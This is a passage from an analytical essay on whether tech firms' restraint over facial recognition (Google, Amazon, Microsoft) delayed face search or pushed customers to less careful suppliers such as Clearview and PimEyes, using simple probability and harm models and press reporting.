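But if Clearview had no technical edge, its matching program should have been ordinary, and for years nobody outside the company could tell whether it was. Clearview told Atlanta's police that it scored 98.6 percent on a test with a million faces, against 70.4 percent for Google, but it had never submitted that result to the university that runs the test. It also advertised 100 percent accuracy based on a trial in which an acquaintance of Ton-That's submitted the faces of 834 federal and state legislators and the program identified them all. This was about as easy a test as one could devise, because politicians' pictures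 are all over the web.

In 2021, Clearview sent its program to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition. Police had already been using it for more than two years. Hill reported in the New York Times that November that Clearview had ranked in the top ten of nearly 100 suppliers at finding the right face among millions. It did less well in a version of the test that simulates controlling entry to a building.

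Clearview's program was good, and better than "ethical arbitrage" might suggest to a reader who took the phrase to mean selling freely available software. Hill's claim still holds, because several other suppliers did about as well and had not built a public face search from the whole web. NIST also tests the program without the photo collection that set Clearview apart. Police officers told Hill that Clearview could handle hats, glasses and averted faces where their old systems failed. But they were comparing a new program and billions of photos with an old program and a mugshot file, so their experience can't show how much of the improvement came from the program and how much from the photos.

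Clearview's willingness to scrape photos when other companies would not probably also helped improve its technology. It trained its network on the scraped photos, including blurry and awkward ones that a careful company would have had trouble getting permission to use. By 2021 it had a technical strength that it had lacked in 2017.

### Why somebody usually releases

Clearview's success did not depend on any particular weakness at Google. When many people can release a technology, each may be unlikely to do so and a release may still be very likely. Suppose *n* actors can each release it, each does so with probability *p*, and their choices are independent. One actor holds back with probability 1 − p. All of them hold back with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one releases is

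1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each actor independently has a 5 percent chance of releasing the capability, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent among 20 actors and over 99 percent among 100.

By the same formula, if one of the 20 promises never to release the technology, the chance that someone does falls from 64 to 62 percent. With 100 actors, the same promise lowers it by about 0.03 percentage points. A firm's sincere promise can therefore have little effect on whether the technology comes out, though it may still affect when it does and who ends up with it.

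The number of actors able to build face search, *n*, grew quickly. Only a few laboratories could have built a good system in 2011, but after 2015 anyone who could program had a free starting point. For a while, according to Hill, Google and Facebook bought small start-ups that were building the same technology. Each purchase reduced *n*, but this approach stops working once new actors appear faster than anyone can buy them.

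Real choices are not independent, which can greatly change the chance of a release. Suppose there is an even chance that a strict privacy law will pass. If it does, nobody releases. If it doesn't, each actor releases with probability 10 percent. Each actor's overall chance is still 5 percent, but the chance of a release among 20 actors is 44 percent, compared with 64 percent if their choices were independent. Among 100 actors it is 50 percent instead of 99, because nobody releases if the law passes, however many actors there are.

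Firms' choices can also be linked in the opposite way, when one firm's refusal leaves a market open for another. Suppose exactly one of 20 firms always enters that market, and each is equally likely to be the one. Each firm again has a 5 percent chance of releasing the capability, but it is certain that one of them will.

Both kinds of link seem to have operated here. The large firms faced much the same pressure from the press, campaigners and the law, so their refusals were closer to one decision than to several. Very little of that pressure applied to Clearview, then an unknown start-up, or to PimEyes, then a hobby project in Poland. The large firms' absence also left the whole market to whoever came next. Counting the famous companies that held back would therefore have been a poor way to forecast whether anyone would release the capability.

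### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg set out a narrower version of the argument, which explains how a release can happen even if everyone means well. In their model, any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. Each wants the common good, estimates with some error whether the action would do more good than harm, and acts if the estimate is positive. The most optimistic person therefore decides the outcome, and in a large group that person is likely to be badly wrong.

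If V is the true value of the action and eᵢ is person i's error in judging it, that person acts when V + eᵢ > 0. If the action is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, one person alone mistakes it for a good idea about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 58 percent among five people with independent errors and 97 percent among 20. This is the earlier formula, with *p* now arising from honest misjudgement.

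To remedy this, Bostrom and colleagues propose that each person give weight to the others' judgement. Someone who sees that everyone else able to act has declined should suspect that they have overestimated the value of acting.

Clearview fits part of this description. Kolbe-Guyot concludes from Hill's book that the founders knew about the dangers but interpreted them differently. When people who tried the app were first amazed and then disturbed, the founders attributed this to "future shock" and expected it to pass. Ton-That has said he is devoting his career to helping police solve terrible crimes and protect victims. Perhaps he believed the benefits were larger than Google thought.

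The assumption of a shared goal is harder to accept. The founders offered the tool to hotels, a grocery magnate and a foreign government before they settled on police, which looks more like a search for a customer than a judgement about the public good. They pitched it to Hungary as a way to keep out the government's political opponents. HuffPost found that people involved with Clearview appeared to have gone to great lengths to hide their links to the company and to one another. That doesn't prove bad intent, but it suggests they expected others to disapprove.

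Google had far more to lose than Clearview, so it was not considering only the public good when it withheld face search. The two companies could have agreed exactly on how much harm the technology would do and still have chosen differently.

Clearview's founders could also have known that Google had withheld its tool, since Schmidt's remarks about it were public by 2017. Such knowledge is supposed to counter the unilateralist's curse by making a firm doubt its own estimate of whether to release. If the founders knew, it did not have that effect, and they may well have seen the empty market as an opportunity. More discussion between the companies would probably not have stopped them.

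## Whether holding back delayed face search

Google's restraint did not keep face search off the market, but it may have delayed it. The longest possible delay runs from 31 May 2011, when Schmidt said Google had withheld the technology, to the launch of the first comparable service. That period ranges from under five years to about eight, depending on which service counts as comparable.

### Three possible end dates

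FindFace, an app launched in Russia on 18 February 2016, let people photograph a stranger and find that person's profile on VKontakte, a popular Russian social network. *The end of privacy* (Turovsky, 2016) reports that N-Tech.Lab, a Moscow start-up with fewer than ten employees and four servers, supplied the matching program. Maxim Perlin, who worked in advertising, hired two developers and a manager to turn the program into a dating app. Perlin said the app could identify about 70 percent of VKontakte's users. That spring, members of an anonymous forum used it to find women who had appeared in pornography, and wrote to the women's husbands and friends.

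PimEyes followed in 2017. By October 2018 the company was telling visitors to its site to upload a photo of the person they wanted to find, according to CNN Business' *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool*. Clearview had a working app around the same time, but its free trials spread among American police mostly in 2019.

| Service | End date | Who could use it | Time since May 2011 |
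|---|---|---|---|
| FindFace | February 2016 | Anyone, for faces on VKontakte | 4 years 9 months |
| PimEyes | March 2017, when its web address was registered | Anyone | Nearly 6 years |
| Clearview | 2019 | Mostly police | About 8 years |

NameTag, from 2014, is an even earlier candidate. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman, 2014) describes it as the first commercial app to identify people from their online profiles. But it relied on partners such as dating sites for its named faces, so it wasn't closely comparable to a search of the whole web.

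### Why the real delay was shorter

These gaps are upper bounds because they assume that Google would have launched a web-wide face search on the day Schmidt spoke. If the product had needed another two years, every gap in the table would be two years shorter. If it had not been ready until 2017, FindFace would have come first anyway.

Google probably would have needed time, since Schmidt's figures suggest the tool was still weak. Other researchers were running into limits too. Acquisti (2012) told a US Senate subcommittee, in *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties*, that one university team's computers would have taken over four hours to compare one face with photos of 280 million Americans.

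Speed alone would not have delayed Google for long, because a search splits easily across machines, and a thousand times the computing power would cut four hours to about 15 seconds. False matches were a harder problem. Acquisti testified that error rates were halving about every two years. At that pace, a program from early 2016 would make about a fifth as many errors as one from mid-2011, and a program from mid-2019 about a sixteenth as many.

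The photo collections were also growing. Facebook's users had reportedly uploaded more than 90 billion photos by 2012 and over 250 billion by 2014. A face search service launched in 2011 would have failed to identify many people whom a later one could.

Counting from Schmidt's announcement may understate the delay, because CNN reported in March 2011 that Google had had the technical means for face search for years.

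### Almost no delay, or several years?

FindFace, PimEyes and Clearview's forerunner appeared within about 13 months of each other, in three different countries, soon after Facebook and Google published their neural network designs. The published research therefore seems to have determined when face search appeared. Artem Kukharenko, the programmer behind N-Tech.Lab, began pitching to investors in spring 2015. That autumn he entered his program in a University of Washington competition, where it beat Google's in one test by 73.3 percent to 70.5 but lost another by 52 percent to 74.5. If a few people needed only about a year once the methods were public, Google's restraint delayed face search only if Google could have launched a useful product before about 2015.

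Google might also have launched only its tamer opt-in app, since anything bolder would have run into Illinois law.

The evidence for a delay of several years includes what outsiders could already do. In experiments presented in 2011, Acquisti and his colleagues took webcam photos of 93 people on a college campus and compared them with photos from the college's Facebook network. Using PittPatt, a commercially available program, they identified about a third of the people. They also matched roughly one in ten pseudonymous profiles on a dating site to a Facebook profile from the same city. These searches covered far fewer people than a national one would, but Google had far more computers and photos than the three academics did. Acquisti told the Senate that firms' worries about how consumers would react limited consumer products more than the technology did.

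An imperfect tool could also have attracted many users. The Guardian's *New app spells the end of anonymity* reports that FindFace had 500,000 users about two months after its launch, although its founders claimed only 70 percent reliability. Schmidt's figure for Google in 2011 was 50 percent for people with enough photos online. The two figures come from different tests, but comparing them gives no reason to think Google was five years away from a usable product.

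If Google could have launched a crude face search of the web sometime between 2012 and 2015, the delay was roughly one to four years counting to FindFace, or two to five counting to PimEyes. The lower half of each range seems more likely, because false matches were an obstacle and Google's lawyers would have been another.

### Buying the start-ups

A leading firm can also delay other firms. Hill credits Google and Facebook with doing this by buying small companies working on the same technology, but the individual purchases had mixed effects.

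Google bought PittPatt in July 2011, months after backing away from its own face recognition app, according to International Business Times' *Google Buys Facial Recognition Software Developer PittPatt*. Engadget's *Google acquires PittPatt, wants to know you on a face-to-face basis* (2011) noted that PittPatt was a three-person firm, so Google now employed the people who had written the software used in the campus experiment. But others still knew about the experiment. That August, Acquisti's team demonstrated a phone app that tried to recognize a stranger and displayed personal information over their face. The team never intended to release the app, but a less scrupulous team could have built the same thing.

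Face.com let outside developers add face recognition to their own apps, and tens of thousands of engineers had signed up when Facebook bought the company in June 2012 for a reported $60 million. In July, Face.com gave them 30 days' notice that the service would close, though it had promised only weeks earlier to keep supporting them (The Next Web, 2012). One developer complained of months of wasted work. But Lambda Labs, another start-up, was already offering a replacement in private testing, so the closure probably delayed most of these developers by months rather than years.

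Facebook's purchase of Face.com may have brought face search closer. Two years later, Face.com's chief technology officer, Yaniv Taigman, was lead author on Facebook's DeepFace paper, which helped developers outside Facebook. Such purchases also made start-ups more attractive to investors. When Kukharenko was raising money for what became N-Tech.Lab, he pointed to the face recognition and neural network companies that Google, Facebook and Apple had bought, including Face.com.

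Neither company seems to have bought these firms to protect strangers' privacy, so any delay to others was a side effect. Facebook had been Face.com's biggest customer and wanted the technology for itself.

### The ban on Google Glass

In 2013, only developers and testers had Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display. That May, members of Congress wrote to Google to ask whether it would allow facial recognition on the device. About two weeks later, Google announced that it would not approve facial recognition apps "at this time" and would not add the feature to its own products without "strong privacy protections" (Chapman, 2013). The rule covered any app that used the camera or microphone to immediately identify someone other than the user.

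The ban stopped some legitimate projects. Lance Nanek, a developer, had built an app that let doctors look at a patient and see their allergies and prescriptions. He told MIT Technology Review that other devices would not be a substitute, because a doctor would have to stop, take a photo and look at a screen (*Google Irks Developers with Ruling on Facial-Recognition Apps*, 2013).

Google's ban on facial recognition on Glass did not stop people willing to bypass Google. The approval process applied only to apps installed through the official channel, and developers could load others directly onto the device, according to The Next Web (2013). One marketing director who had tried Glass called the ban "purely symbolic" in The Guardian's *Google 'bans' facial recognition on Google Glass* (2013).

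A device maker's ban on face search apps can keep the feature from ordinary users even when hobbyists have it, because most people never install software the maker has not approved. But very few people ever wore Google Glass, so Google's ban on such apps for it can't have delayed face search by much.

### The letters to Clearview

After Hill exposed Clearview in January 2020, companies including Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Venmo and LinkedIn sent it cease-and-desist letters, according to Axios' *Tech giants hammer facial recognition startup* (2020). Twitter also told Clearview to delete everything it had collected.

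Clearview refused, and Ton-That claimed a free-speech right under the First Amendment to copy photos that anyone could see. He had some legal support for copying public web pages. As Gizmodo Australia pointed out, a federal appeals court had ruled the previous September in favour of an analytics firm that scraped LinkedIn. A year later, Hill (2021) wrote in *Clearview AI scraped the internet to build a facial-recognition tool* that the companies had sent their letters "to no avail". The letters came too late to delay Clearview's launch, since hundreds of police agencies were already using its 3 billion photos.

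Similar threats may have worked better against weaker targets. In 2019 a three-person team opened SearchFace, a site that matched faces to VKontakte profiles. VKontakte threatened legal action, and the site stopped linking to the profiles, according to Biometric Update's *Site using facial recognition to match photos from Russian social media network*. Without the links, a match was much less useful for identifying someone.

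Control over photos had also limited FindFace. Perlin wanted to add other networks, but Facebook and Instagram did not let outside developers extract images, so FindFace could search only VKontakte, which did. Facebook's technical and contractual barriers seem to have kept most of its users out of the first popular face search tool, though Clearview later ignored those barriers.

### Existence and reach

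A face search can exist for years without many people using it. In mid-2020 two German reporters used PimEyes to find further photos of 93 out of 94 members of the German parliament, but the company said it had about 350 paying subscribers, Laufer and Meineck report in *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*. FindFace was much more popular, with 1.3 million downloads by June 2016, but almost all of them were in one part of the world.

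Google or Facebook could have put face search into products that already had far more users than FindFace. Facebook had about 900 million users in 2012. If one in a hundred had tried a face search, that would have been 9 million people, about seven times the number of FindFace downloads.

The number of users is only a rough guide to harm, because one police search can lead to a wrongful arrest and one PimEyes subscriber can publish a stranger's name to a large audience. *'Too dangerous'* (Allyn, 2023) describes TikTok videos with many millions of views in which people use PimEyes and other tools to identify strangers. Still, restraint by the largest firms probably limited the technology's reach more than it delayed its arrival, and it continued to limit reach after the small entrants had launched.

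Withdrawing a capability is also harder than withholding it. N-Tech.Lab closed FindFace to the public after two years and turned to businesses and the Moscow government. By February 2019, two mathematicians had opened FindClone, which offered anyone the same kind of search for about $5 a month, according to AlgorithmWatch's *War Crimes OSINT, Harassment, Doxxing Police and Protesters*.

### What a delay is worth

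One can write the value of a delay to the public as

value = D × H + P

where D is the number of years gained, H is the net harm avoided in each of those years, and P is the later harm that people avoid because they used the time to prepare. H is a net figure because face search also does good, such as helping to find missing children. If the good outweighs the harm, H is negative and the delay is a loss.

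Suppose, with invented numbers, that a public face search leads to 5,000 serious cases of stalking and harassment a year and prevents 2,000 equally serious crimes. H is then 3,000, and a three-year delay avoids a net 9,000 cases. If legislators use those years to pass a law that prevents 500 cases a year for the first ten years after launch, P is 5,000 and the delay is worth 14,000 cases. A six-month delay with no preparation is worth only 1,500 cases.

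P can also be negative, because people keep uploading photos during a delay and the tool can search all of them when it arrives. If those extra photos led to 1,000 more cases a year for ten years, P would be −10,000, and a three-year delay would do slightly more harm than good. A weak but well-publicized face search in 2012 might have taught people to be careful sooner. Alexander Kabakov, an investor in N-Tech.Lab, made this argument for FindFace, calling it "a warning of some kind". The argument has some merit, though Kabakov stood to profit from the product.

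The formula also leaves out how many people use the product, because D counts only the years before anyone launches. Suppose a small entrant arrives with a tenth of the users that Google would have had, and does a tenth of the harm. If Google keeps holding back, it still avoids 2,700 cases a year. Over five years that is 13,500 cases, more than the 9,000 avoided by the delay itself.

### What people did with the time

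Regulators noticed the problem early. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, asked the Federal Trade Commission in early 2012 for a moratorium on commercial face recognition until legal standards existed, according to EPIC's *Google Bans Facial Recognition Glass Apps* (2013). The commission took comments and held workshops, the Department of Commerce began talks on commercial uses, and European data regulators issued guidelines for mobile and online services. Acquisti warned the Senate that industry self-regulation was unlikely to be enough.

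Some places had or passed laws that later mattered, but Congress did not pass a national one, and the sites hosting the photos did not stop Clearview from copying them.

FindFace could have been a warning. Newspapers outside Russia were reporting on the harassment by May 2016, before Clearview's founders had registered their first company. Yet when Hill began calling legal experts about Clearview in 2019, they told her they had never heard of anything like it.

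## Whether customers moved to less careful suppliers

A firm that turns customers away may do harm if they go to a less careful supplier. Brad Smith raised this worry in an interview at a Washington Post online conference on 11 June 2020, where he also announced that Microsoft would not sell facial recognition to US police. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said that if all the responsible companies left the market "to those that are not prepared to make a stand", the result might not serve the country or its Black citizens well. The next day Meyer and Murray (2020), in *U.S. tech firms are pausing facial recognition, but that creates a problem*, called this the obvious difficulty and extended it to China, whose government had made winning in AI a national priority.

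Smith used the argument to call for a law that would bind everyone. A less scrupulous company could use it to justify selling to anybody, since almost every supplier can point to a worse one. Whether the argument holds in a given case depends on a few quantities.

### When restraint backfires

Suppose a firm stops supplying *q* units, which might be searches or licences, and each unit did harm *a*. Other suppliers replace a share *L* of them, the leakage rate, and each replacement does harm *b*. The firm's restraint removes harm of q × a and the replacements add harm of q × L × b, so

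change in harm = q × (L × b − a)

Restraint backfires when L × b > a.

In an example where the firm supplies 100 units (q = 100) that each do 1 unit of harm (a = 1), and other suppliers' units each do 2 (b = 2), total harm is 100 before the firm stops. If other suppliers then replace 60 of those units (L = 0.6), harm rises to 120. If they replace 40 (L = 0.4), it falls to 80. Harm stays the same when L = a/b, which here is 0.5.

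If the other suppliers are just as careful as the firm that left, restraint reduces harm as long as they replace less than all of what it supplied. If they are more careful, restraint reduces harm even when every customer finds another supplier.

L can also be greater than 1, because a cheaper supplier may encourage more use. Clearview charged Atlanta's police a small fraction of what its rivals bid, and most of its free trials allowed unlimited searches for 30 days. A department that switched from an expensive system to Clearview might well search more often. If the suppliers were equally careful and L were 1.3, harm would rise by 30 percent.

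Both *a* and *b* are net of any good the searches do. In a statement to the US Senate, Ton-That said a federal task force using Clearview had identified 311 missing and exploited children in three weeks. This is the seller's own example, but someone who thinks most police searches are like it would make *a* and *b* negative. Restraint would then do harm by preventing useful searches, and leakage would reduce that harm.

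### What the three firms gave up

Amazon, IBM and Microsoft gave up few customers in June 2020. *Amazon bans police use of face recognition technology for a year* (Pisani and O'Brien, 2020) reports that Clare Garvie, a Georgetown researcher, had searched public records and found only two US agencies using or testing Amazon's Rekognition. The Orlando police had tested it and decided against it, which left the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon as the only known user.

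More than 150 of that office's officers ran over 1,000 searches in a single year, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*. Amazon may have had other customers, but the ACLU complained to PBS Frontline of little transparency about how many departments used Amazon's service. Microsoft had no US police customers, and IBM kept supporting its existing clients.

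By comparison, people at US public agencies ran almost 340,000 Clearview searches between 2018 and February 2020, according to leaked data that BuzzFeed News obtained. If Washington County had moved all its searches to Clearview, Clearview's traffic would have grown by roughly 1 percent.

Garvie called Amazon's pause "an important symbolic step" by a company that was not a major player. Nick Ingelbrecht, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said much the same of all three companies in CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face* (2020). Gartner had counted more than 80 facial recognition vendors worldwide in 2019.

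### Who kept selling

US police had long bought facial recognition from companies that most people have never heard of. Pisani and O'Brien name NEC of Tokyo, Motorola Solutions of Chicago and the European firms Idemia, Gemalto and Cognitec. *Tech Giants Face Off With Police*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting from June 2020, reports that Clearview had 2,400 police customers in the United States and Canada and that NEC had 20 agencies as customers. Idemia worked with the New York police.

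These counts exaggerate Clearview's lead. At least some of its 2,400 accounts were free trials, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*. NEC also reached police through resellers such as DataWorks Plus in South Carolina, which build other companies' matching programs into their own systems.

None of the smaller or less famous firms that CNN contacted planned to stop selling to police. Ayonix, a Japanese company, had 60 to 70 police contracts, some of them American, and its chief executive, Sadi Vural, called police departments "good customers". Rustom Kanga of the Australian firm iOmniscient said police needed the tools to find lost children and stop terrorists. NEC said in a statement that it was "committed to continuing to partner" with law enforcement, and Clearview confirmed that it would continue too.

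Cognitec's marketing manager said that police should treat a match only as a lead and that the company no longer offered a tool for identifying suspects in the field. But the company's website still listed such a tool.

Several executives told CNN that their larger rivals had acted for political reasons. These executives had a clear commercial incentive of their own, because facial recognition was a main or growing part of their business. "This is their bread and butter," Ingelbrecht said. Stopping would have cost NEC or Cognitec far more than it cost Microsoft.

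Police departments that wanted to replace Amazon had many other suppliers to choose from, even before the pause. Willamette Week's *Amazon Sold Powerful Facial Recognition Software to the Washington County Sheriff* (2018) mentions that police in nearby Gresham had bought similar technology from another supplier that April.

The less famous vendors have continued to do well. Rank One, now called ROC, won a Justice Department contract in September 2026 for facial recognition and other video analysis. The contract could be worth more than $64 million, according to *Second US federal biometrics contract win of 2026 for ROC* (Burt, 2026).

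### Clearview before and after June 2020

Clearview had spread across the country before IBM, Amazon or Microsoft announced their pauses, so the pauses can't explain that spread. By February 2020 it had users at public agencies in every state except Vermont. BuzzFeed News found that a client list from the same month, which also covers companies and foreign agencies, shows 2,228 organisations and nearly 500,000 searches.

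Customers who switched suppliers might still explain some of what followed Amazon's pause. The most suggestive case is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which signed a $224,000 contract with Clearview in August 2020, two months after the pause began. But Garvie's search had not found ICE among Rekognition's users, and the agency told BuzzFeed News that its investigators had begun a paid pilot of Clearview in June 2019, a year before the pause. ICE seems much more likely to have signed the contract because the pilot went well than because it needed a replacement for Rekognition.

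The number of searches doesn't suggest a rush to Clearview either.

| Date | Searches so far | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | Almost 340,000 | Leaked data on US public agencies |
| March 2023 | Nearly 1 million | Clearview, for US police |
| June 2024 | 2 million | Clearview, for law enforcement |

The 2023 figure comes from the BBC's *Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police*, which notes that police have not confirmed it. The 2024 figure comes from The Record's *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year*. All three figures seem to be running totals. If so, police ran roughly 215,000 searches a year between early 2020 and early 2023, not far above the average of the previous two years, when Clearview was still new to many departments. The rate then rose to about 800,000 a year. If the pauses had sent many customers to Clearview,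 the jump would probably have come in 2020 or 2021 rather than in 2023. However, the figures cover slightly different groups, and the pandemic occurred between the 2020 and 2023 counts.

Customer numbers are even harder to interpret. Ton-That claimed in March 2021 that 3,100 law enforcement agencies had used Clearview, but told Reuters in February 2022 that many of these customers were on trials, according to The Star's *Facial recognition company Clearview AI seeks first big deals, discloses research chief* (2022).

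Clearview took several years to turn this popularity into money. It had $16 million in annual recurring revenue in 2024 and was not yet profitable, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs*. Its known federal contracts were mostly small:

| Agency | Value | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | $50,000 | Signed December 2019 |
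| ICE | $224,000 | Signed August 2020 |
| ICE | $2.3 million | Ended 2024 |
| FBI | $335,000 | Due to end February 2025 |
| Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE | $1.1 million | Due to end September 2025 |
| ICE | About $10 million | 2025 |
| Customs and Border Protection | $225,000 | Signed February 2026, for one year |

Biometric Update's *Clearview betting on political ties to grow federal contracts* reports the three contracts that ended or were due to end in 2024 and 2025, and BISI's *Clearview AI and the expansion of US border security* reports the last two. The seven contracts total about $14 million, less than a quarter of what ROC's one Justice Department contract could be worth.

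Most of that money came in 2025, five years after the pauses. Clearview's new co-chief executive, Hal Lambert, was a fundraiser for Donald Trump and expected the new administration to be friendlier. He said the previous four years had been "very difficult on the federal side" and blamed lawsuits. A change of government and a drive to deport more immigrants explain the ICE deal much better than Amazon's 2020 decision does.

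Clearview was still finding buyers in late 2026. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs had been using Clearview for months when it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases without competitive bidding. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a prototype the company has built that would follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates. This added research could make each search more intrusive, and so raise *b*, even if the number of searches stayed the same.

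### Were the other suppliers less careful?

Outside accuracy tests only partly support the assumption behind Smith's warning, that the firms leaving the market were the careful ones. Microsoft's program did very well in the US government's tests in 2018, but as of June 2020 IBM and Amazon had never submitted theirs. NEC had submitted its program, which was among the most accurate. The testers also found no detectable demographic bias in one of NEC's algorithms.

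Amazon also responded poorly to criticism. When the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini found racial and gender disparities in commercial systems, Microsoft and IBM improved theirs, while Amazon publicly attacked her methods. An ACLU test of Amazon's program had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots. A sheriff who replaced Amazon with NEC would have moved to a better-tested product.

Amazon also exercised little control over how police used its service. It recommended that they disregard any match scored below 99 percent, but Washington County used no threshold at all. Privacy SOS quoted Teresa Carlson, an Amazon vice president, as saying in 2018 that the company had not "drawn any red lines" around sales to government and often did not know everything its customers did with the tool. Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, told PBS Frontline that Amazon would cut off any customer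 with a documented record of abuse, but it would rarely have such a record if it often didn't know what its customers were doing.

Clearview was considerably less careful. Before March 2020 it let almost any officer sign up without a superior's approval, told them to "run wild" and encouraged them to try the app on friends and family. Officials at 34 public bodies told BuzzFeed News that they had found employees using it without permission. Another 69 organisations denied that anyone had used it, then discovered that someone had. Police in Alameda, California, kept running searches with it after the city's elected leaders had banned facial recognition.

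Clearview kept logs, including how many searches each organisation ran and when it last ran one, but logs protect people only if somebody with authority reads them. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, stopped paying for Clearview because they could not get the company to comply fully with an audit, and some of their officers then signed up for free trials.

Clearview was also loose about who could buy its product. Ton-That said on television in February 2020 that it was "strictly for law enforcement", but more than 200 companies had accounts. People at the department store chain Macy's, a paying customer, had run over 6,000 searches. Clearview later said it was closing every account that did not belong to a government body, according to ITPro's *Clearview AI to end relationships with private companies*.

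Exposure seems to have made Clearview somewhat more careful. After March 2020 it began to require a superior's approval for trials and an administrator to monitor use. A year later its website said officers had to enter a case number before searching. These rules are sensible, but they depend on officers entering case numbers honestly and superiors paying attention.

Clearview AI's promises about how its product is used are harder to rely on. The company told human rights campaigners that police used the product only to investigate past crimes, and that it was not meant for surveillance of protests. BuzzFeed News reported that people at public agencies had used it to look for Black Lives Matter protesters. The 2026 border contract covers "tactical targeting", which is hard to reconcile with investigating only past crimes.

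PimEyes is the least careful about who searches for whom, because it does not enforce its rule against searching for other people. But it requires anyone who wants their face removed from the results to send a copy of an identity document, which US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) complained about in a letter to the company's owner.

PimEyes has also said that it blocks its service in Illinois because of the state's biometric law. In April 2023, prosecutors in Chicago tried the service from a computer and a phone in the state. They got results for all four Illinois residents they searched for, including one private citizen, according to the Cook County State's Attorney's *Data Privacy Alert*.

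Whether switching suppliers increased harm depends on where customers went. Moving from Amazon to NEC probably did not raise the harm per search and may have lowered it. Moving to Clearview as it was in 2019 probably would have raised it a good deal.

### The harm on record

By July 2020 the Detroit police faced a complaint over what the ACLU called the country's first known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition. CNN reported that the state police system used in the case contained two matching programs, one of them NEC's. NEC was one of the best-tested suppliers, but accuracy in a laboratory does not protect someone if the photo is poor or officers treat a lead as proof.

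After false matches, other people have since been arrested for crimes they did not commit. Ton-That blamed such arrests on poor policing, according to Biometric Update's *Miami police use Clearview's facial recognition in shoplifting investigations*. He is partly right, because the police decide whom to arrest, but a supplier that gave officers an app without training them shares some responsibility. The effect of policing also makes *b* difficult to measure, because the same program can do very different amounts of harm in two departments.

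The best-documented harm from Clearview is police searching without permission. The Los Angeles police found that more than 25 officers had run nearly 475 unauthorised searches, and the department then banned commercial facial recognition. Nobody knows how many of the people they searched for were suspects. Wrongful arrests leave court records, but someone whose face an officer looked up out of curiosity will probably never find out.

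Private individuals cause most of the harm done with PimEyes. The Cook County prosecutors say people have used it for cyberstalking and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details against their will). They give no numbers, and many victims would have no way of knowing how a stalker found them.

People disagree about whether some uses are harmful. In 2025 a group led by the activist Dominick Skinner used PimEyes to identify at least 20 ICE officers. Skinner said the site could identify a partly covered face if at least 35 percent was visible. The group published the officers' names but not their addresses. Blackburn argued that this endangered officers and their families, because a name is enough to find an address. Supporters could answer that the public should be able to identify officers who exercise such power. ICE was also paying Clearview to identify other people at the time.

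Customers who lost access to Amazon's or IBM's software in 2020 had no obvious reason to turn to PimEyes, which serves the public. If the harms from PimEyes count as displacement, they result from Google's and Facebook's decision to withhold face search years earlier.

### Fewer users, and tools police already had

One reply to the displacement argument is that small suppliers reach too few people to replace much of what a large firm could have supplied. If one in a hundred Facebook members had tried a face search, FindFace's downloads would have equaled about 14 percent of those users. At that ratio, FindFace would have had to do about seven times as much harm per user as Facebook before Facebook's decision to withhold face search increased total harm.

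A sevenfold difference is unlikely but possible. Facebook would have had lawyers and a reputation to protect, and it could have let people opt out. The users of a small and notorious tool may also include an unusually large share of stalkers, because people with a strong reason to find a stranger will make the effort to look for such a tool. Even so, a difference that large would be surprising if Facebook had offered anything close to an open search.

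The usual answer for police is that they already had the technology. Garvie's centre at Georgetown found in 2016 that about one in four state or local police departments had access to facial recognition, and that nearly half of American adults were in a police face database. Amazon's refusal to sell its program changed very little for a department that already used NEC's.

Police often used Clearview in addition to a mugshot search system rather than as a substitute for one. Chicago's police first searched local mugshots with a system from DataWorks. "If there's no match, we try Clearview," a representative told BuzzFeed News. Amazon's program competed with the DataWorks system, so police had reason to want Clearview whether or not Amazon was in the market.

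### Can anyone estimate the leakage rate?

The best evidence on leakage (*L*) in June 2020 comes from a single customer. After Amazon's announcement, the Washington County Sheriff's Office said it was suspending its use of facial recognition indefinitely. The office was Amazon's only known active police customer, and its leakage at that point was zero. There is no obvious public record of the office later buying a replacement, but that is weak evidence that it didn't use one, because many agencies did not know what their own officers were using.

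One sheriff's office is too small a sample to estimate how often customers switch suppliers, but it shows that they don't always do so, even when other suppliers are eager to sell. The protests that pushed Amazon to stop also put pressure on the office, and buying from NEC the following week would have looked bad. In a year with fewer protests, the office might have bought from NEC.

The sales Amazon and Microsoft would have made later are a bigger gap. Microsoft in particular might have won many police contracts by now. Some of that business presumably went to NEC, Idemia, ROC or Clearview, but nobody can say how much or which of them gained most. Even *q* is a guess for Google and Facebook, because they never offered face search for sale.

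Researchers could narrow the range for police by finding the agencies that had used or considered the three companies' products and tracing what each bought after June 2020. Purchasing records would miss free trials, through which many officers first got Clearview. An estimate from those records alone would probably be too low, especially for moves to Clearview, the supplier that worried people most.

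## Whether restraint shaped norms and law

When Amazon and Microsoft declined to sell facial recognition to police in June 2020, both said they wanted Congress to regulate police use of it. A good law would also have bound NEC, Idemia and Clearview, so it would hardly have mattered that Amazon gave up only one known police customer and Microsoft none. Google's earlier decision to withhold face search might have had a less visible effect, by making it something that respectable companies did not sell.

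Restraint could change other people's conduct in several ways, and each should leave different evidence.

| How restraint might work | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| A firm that knows the technology signals that it is dangerous | Other suppliers stop, and campaigners and lawmakers cite the firm |
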